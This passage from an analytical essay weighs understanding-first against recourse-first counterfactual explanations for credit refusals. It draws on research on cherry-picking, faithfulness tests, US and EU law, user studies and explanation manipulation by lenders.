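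Earlier work by Kasirzadeh and Smart complicates this. They describe Nora, who earns $40,000 and is turned down for a mortgage. "If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have received the loan" seems straightforward. But "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" requires us to imagine someone identical to Nora except for her race. They argue that this may require an incoherent idea of race, and that social categories may mostly not allow this kind of change. Yet if the model used race unfairly, an explanation should mention it.

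The best solution is probably to make the claim about the model's data rather than the person. "If the entry for race had been different, the model would have approved the application" doesn't require anyone to imagine a different Nora, and the lender can check it by running the model. This works when race is an input, but it doesn't help much when the model picks up race indirectly, through addresses or schools, because there is no single entry to change.

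### Pre-registering the method

Scientists try to prevent p-hacking by pre-registering their studies, which means publishing the planned analysis before they see the results. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanation providers do something similar by stating their method's assumptions in advance and not exploring counterfactuals in real time to find one they like.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lender choosing its rule to suit the explanation it wants to give. The lender turns down a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and has five counterfactuals to choose from. If it prefers the fewest changes, the best one is to earn €3,000 more and be a man. To avoid saying that, the lender announces that it prefers the shortest overall distance, measured by a standard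 formula. The best one is then to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older. Both rules are respectable, so an outsider who sees only the second has no reason to be suspicious. If the lender had committed to the first rule beforehand, it couldn't have switched.

But Hinns and colleagues point out that even an auditor with full access to the published procedure can't rule out that the provider tried other procedures first and didn't disclose them. The auditor can check only that the explanation follows from the published one. They therefore want industries such as banking to agree on shared standards, including which method to use and how to rank the results, so that each lender has fewer choices to make.

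Pre-registration has a deeper limit for understanding-first. It stops a provider from changing its rule to suit the answer, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the provider's own fixed ranking. A lender could openly commit to reporting only actionable changes, follow that rule in every case, and never cherry-pick by this definition. But it would also never tell a 65-year-old that her age counted against her. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh therefore need a requirement to report the core reason as well as pre-registration.

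Ending all real-time exploration might hurt applicants. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to overturn a past one. A decision is contestable only if the person gets enough information to demand that it be revoked. Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. The 65-year-old could enter her real income and debt with an age of 55, and one query would show her that age had made the difference. She would be searching selectively too, but for evidence against the lender, which the lender has little reason to look for. Her suspicion would have to be roughly right, though, and Huang and Grote warn that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. Restricting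 what the lender may explore seems sensible, but the argument from hacking gives much less reason to restrict the applicant.

### Objections to understanding-first

Many applicants care more about getting the loan than about understanding the refusal, and telling someone only that she is too old may seem cruel as well as useless. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that a lender may still offer recourse alongside the main reason. The 65-year-old could learn that her age counted most against her, and that she would still have got the loan with 20 more income and 30 less debt. Giving her both is better than giving her either alone. It also greatly narrows the dispute with defenders of recourse, because Venkatasubramanian and Alfano never said that advice should replace the reason. The two sides would still disagree about a lender that gives only advice, and perhaps about whether the reason or the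 advice should come first.

A lender can also hack explanations that aim at understanding. Even if it must name the core reason, it can choose a comparison group or a range of cases that makes income look more important than age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that their approach reduces hacking without eliminating it. The reduction could be large. On the scorecard, the lender would have to defend one ranking of three features instead of choosing any of 376 combinations, and an outsider can dispute a ranking much more easily than a true statement about debt.

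The most serious objection is that nobody can yet say reliably which dependencies are core, especially in a model with thousands of interacting features. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe the goal and suggest two places to look, but they don't supply a method, and neither suggestion settles how to rank the dependencies even in a one-line scorecard. This weakens understanding-first as practical guidance more than it weakens the case against recourse-first, because a method limited to actionable changes will always miss the applicant's age, while an imperfect method for finding the core reason will miss it only sometimes.

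## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

Understanding-first tells lenders to report the core reason for a decision, which assumes that there is one to report.

### Is there one main reason?

On the invented scorecard, the answer depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. She is 65, earns 50, owes 70 and scores 41. Each row below compares her with a different person and shows how many points she loses on each factor. A minus sign means she does better.

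| Comparison person | Their score | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, earns 50, no debt | 75 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Aged 50, earns 95, owes 20 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Aged 55, earns 40, owes 65 | 57 | −5 | 1 | 20 |
| Aged 65, earns 82, owes 70 | 57 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The main reason is age in the first row and income in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Requiring a comparison with someone who only just passed doesn't fix the main reason, because the people in the last two rows both score exactly 57 and comparing the applicant with each of them gives a different result. The main reason therefore depends on the comparison, but a lender can't choose the comparison to suit itself if it must use the average for everyone at or just above the pass mark, which is one of the methods in the official US commentary.

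It is also unclear how to check that a stated reason is accurate. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly represents the model's behaviour, and they have many tests for this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any one of three prominent tests can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two. Sufficiency keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports its original output. Comprehensiveness removes those features and checks whether the support drops. Infidelity measures how badly a set of importance scores predicts how the output changes when the inputs change.

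Suppose a model adds 6 points of risk for a past default, a past bankruptcy or both, and 3 points for high debt. An applicant with all three has 9 points and is refused. One explanation of the refusal names the default and another names the debt. Keeping only the default leaves 6 points, while keeping only the debt leaves 3, so the default explanation does better on sufficiency. Removing the default still leaves 9 points because of the bankruptcy, while removing the debt leaves 6, so the debt explanation does better on comprehensiveness.

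Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is mistaken. "We refused you because of your default" could mean that the default was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it, and each test checks a different one of these claims. The explanation is either right or wrong once someone decides which claim it makes. "Core reason" is ambiguous in the same way, so Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would have to specify what a lender is claiming when it names one.

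The purpose of an explanation can help to settle this. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. It divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. Each factor's share is its average effect over every order in which the factors could change. On the scorecard, this would give the points in the table. The bank's researchers allow several reference profiles, but illustrate the method with one at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile close to the approval line fits a notice better, since the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of qualifying.

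They find no such answer for factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, she would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much the score changes when each one changes alone would fix this case. But that method fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because changing only one leaves the score the same, and neither is counted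 as contributing.

### What the law asks for

US law requires lenders to give applicants reasons rather than advice on what to change. The official commentary published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they considered or scored, though they needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues also quote a rule that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Advice limited to changes the applicant can make therefore isn't enough, and the lender doesn't have to give a counterfactual. The legislative history from 1976, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, mentions short residence in the area as a reason worth telling people, although they can change it only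 by waiting.

These duties have survived much deregulation. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how they apply to complex algorithms, but the underlying law and commentary stayed in place. In April 2026 it published a rule, described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, that removes the "effects test" from 21 July. That test let people challenge lending practices for their unequal results without showing that the lender intended to treat anyone differently. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to send notices and the ban on openly unequal treatment remain. Applicants now depend more on evidence of direct discrimination, which they could get from a notice naming age but not from advice about debt.

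EU law leaves more room for counterfactuals. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula isn't enough, but telling them to what extent different data would have led to a different result may be. A counterfactual can therefore count as an explanation of the decision, but the court didn't require it to be one the person could act on.

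Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, including many credit decisions. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is closer to stating a principal reason than to offering recourse. As adopted in 2024, the Act set this right to start in August 2026.

### Which kind of explanation helps people more?

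The best evidence for the recourse side comes from Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They studied lists of the most important features, which US lenders commonly use for adverse action notices, and asked how often such a list would help someone get approved. Their measure is a feature's responsiveness score:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

Aⱼ(x) contains the possible changes to feature j and their effects on other features. The score is the share of those changes that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. He would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always gets him approved, so it scores 1, while age scores 0 because he can't change it.

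Cheon and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three public credit datasets and used SHAP or LIME to list up to four features for each refused applicant. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around the applicant's data. The figures below are for logistic regression and are percentages of all refused applicants.

| Dataset | A change to one feature would be enough | SHAP lists such a feature | LIME lists such a feature |
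|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

Cheon and colleagues call the failures "reasons without recourse". On the home equity data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no feature that would reverse the decision if changed alone. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because 22.2% of the refused applicants couldn't get approved whatever they did, and another 36.8% had to change several features together. SHAP found a useful feature for a little over half of the people whom a single change could help, which is still poor. On the German data, it found no useful features.

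Removing the features that nobody can change raised the share of SHAP lists with a useful feature from 22.7% to 29.7% on the home equity data, and from zero to 34.9% on the German data. Even the German figure is less than half of the 74.2% of applicants whom a single change could help. A useful feature may still be little help if the applicant doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. In a test on more detailed data, one applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%. For another, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists in that test included a feature that worked alone, in the direction people would expect, and for every change beyond some threshold.

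This is strong evidence that a list of important features makes bad advice. It is much weaker evidence on whether advice matters more than reasons, because Cheon and colleagues judge the lists by whether they help people get approved, and not by any other use a reason might have. They would list only responsive features, so they would give no such list to the 59% of refused home equity applicants whom no single change could help. They suggest warning people who need to make several changes at once, and alerting developers or regulators when nothing would help. In one of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings, so advice would be no use to those applicants, though they could still use the reason.

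Even when the goal is recourse, reasons sometimes work better than counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos report experiments in which people acted as careers advisers to students whom a model had turned down for internships. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills. The participants chose up to four courses, each adding a star, to get the student the internship as soon as possible. For most skills, courses ran only in some semesters, and neither the model nor the explanation took this into account.

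Participants saw either a counterfactual, such as the star ratings that would have got the student in, or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three skills with the most weight in the model. Both worked well when the timetable suited the counterfactual. When it didn't, following the counterfactual took three semesters, though other courses would have taken only two. Two more experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment had about 100 participants.

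| Compared with reason codes | Students accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable didn't suit the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% v. 77.2% | 2.90 v. 2.47 |
| Bar chart of importance | 81.0% v. 79.2% | 2.62 v. 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% v. 72.3% | 2.95 v. 2.36 |

In each pair, the reason codes come second. The differences in acceptance in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Most people followed a counterfactual closely even when it meant a delay, whereas with reason codes they more often worked around the timetable. Yet about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment preferred the alternative to reason codes. These results support the view of Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, whom Upadhyay and colleagues cite, that a counterfactual may not be the best way to present recourse and that people may not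 prefer the advice that serves them best.

The second counterfactual also helped when it suited the timetable and the first didn't. Students then needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. When neither suited the timetable, having two didn't shorten the delay. A varied list is therefore useful only if it includes something the person can do, and the carer can't follow any of the four options on the scorecard.

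The two studies seem to disagree about lists of reasons, but they tested them under very different conditions. In Upadhyay and colleagues' study, students could improve every skill, and more stars always helped. In Cheon and colleagues' credit data, many features were impossible to change or helped only within a narrow range. Upadhyay and colleagues' participants could also combine several improvements, whereas Cheon and colleagues counted a feature as useful only if it worked alone. Neither study tested what people gain from learning a reason they can't act on, such as age, and that gain is the main benefit Sullivan and Kasirzadeh claim for understanding.

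### Explanations as evidence of fairness

Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, takes a middle position that avoids ranking advice against understanding. Leben argues that explanations matter to the people affected because they are evidence of whether a past decision was fair. The argument draws on liberal egalitarianism, which holds that it is fair to treat people differently only because of things that were plausibly within their control. On this view, a lender should provide two kinds of counterfactual. One shows that the applicant would have been approved if she had changed something she controlled. The other shows that changing an irrelevant or protected characteristic, such as race or gender, would have made no difference.

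The lender with the scorecard can pass the first test, since raising income by 20 and cutting debt by 30 would have been enough. It fails the second, because the applicant would have scored 61 at age 55. She learns this without anyone having to decide whether age mattered more than income. The second test is also harder to hack than a free search, provided someone other than the lender decides which characteristics to check.

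Leben concludes that neither importance scores nor recourse are essential, which goes too far for importance scores. If the applicant owed 100 instead of 70, she would score 35, and if she were also 55 years old, she would score 55. The lender could then truthfully say that it would have refused her at either age, even though age accounted for 20 of the 22 points she was missing. Leben allows that this kind of evidence comes in degrees, and a lender could deal with the problem by reporting the change in her score as well as the decision, but it would then be reporting how much age mattered.

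### Do explainers choose what suits them?

X-hacking, the search for an equally accurate model with a more convenient explanation, is often easy. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard model on each of 23 public datasets, noted its most important feature, and ran an automated tool for an hour to build alternatives. For about a third of the datasets, the tool found no model that was both more accurate and ranked that feature below the top three. For a similar share, the feature fell below the top three in almost every more accurate model.

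A search aimed at hiding the feature found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and within six minutes for 14 of those. But in longer searches on 92 important features, Sharma and colleagues found no way to hide 20 of them. Hacking works when features carry overlapping information, so that a model can rely on one instead of another. For instance, a lender might replace the applicant's age with the age of their oldest account, and then truthfully report that the applicant's age had no weight.

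In lending, however, an explanation drawn from a hacked model is true of a particular refusal only if the lender used that model to make the decision. A lender could choose such a model before it started taking applications, but it couldn't honestly present one it found afterwards as the model that refused the 65-year-old. She is at greater risk from a lender that keeps its model and searches for a convenient counterfactual or comparison group.

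Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, describe a different threat, in which the owner trains the model so that its explanations mislead. An auditor who runs a standard counterfactual search finds that men and women need to make similarly large changes to get a loan. But the owner knows that a small adjustment to the men's data, such as changing their age by half a year, leads the search to much easier changes. In their tests, the adjustment made the changes needed up to 20 times smaller for the favoured group. Committing to a search method in advance wouldn't stop this, because the owner has trained the model to produce misleading results under that method.

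Companies may also have commercial reasons to shape explanations. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a platform that sells advertising next to explanations. A rejected job applicant who is told she should have known Python would also see an advert for a course. The platform would then have an incentive to add unnecessary features to an explanation because advertisers will pay for them, which Greene and colleagues call a spam explanation. Intent may be hard to prove in such cases. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) describes a grey area between honest error and deliberate deception, in which people knowingly ignore or exploit the limitations of an explanation method. A lender that keeps the filter for actionable changes because it happens to hide age would fall into this grey area.

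The evidence that anyone does this in practice is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues say that they present no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild", and the results of Slack and colleagues come from models they built themselves. This may be partly because there has been little opportunity, since Greene and colleagues observed in 2023 that tools for explaining algorithmic decisions to consumers were still rare. US lenders do send adverse action notices, but these list reasons, so hacking in them is more likely to involve the choice of a reference profile than the choice of a counterfactual.

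Pre-registration is also unproven as a remedy. Sharma and colleagues think it could be valuable if the registered plan covered the whole range of models and settings that an analyst might search, but they don't test it. They also propose that a reviewer build many plausible models from the same data and check whether the reported explanation is unusual among them. This check requires the raw data, which a refused applicant won't have, and an analyst could still have arrived at an unusual explanation honestly. Researchers could test pre-registration fairly cheaply by asking analysts to explain the same refusals, rewarding them for leaving out age, and requiring only some of them to commit to a method beforehand. They could then check whether that group mentioned age more often.
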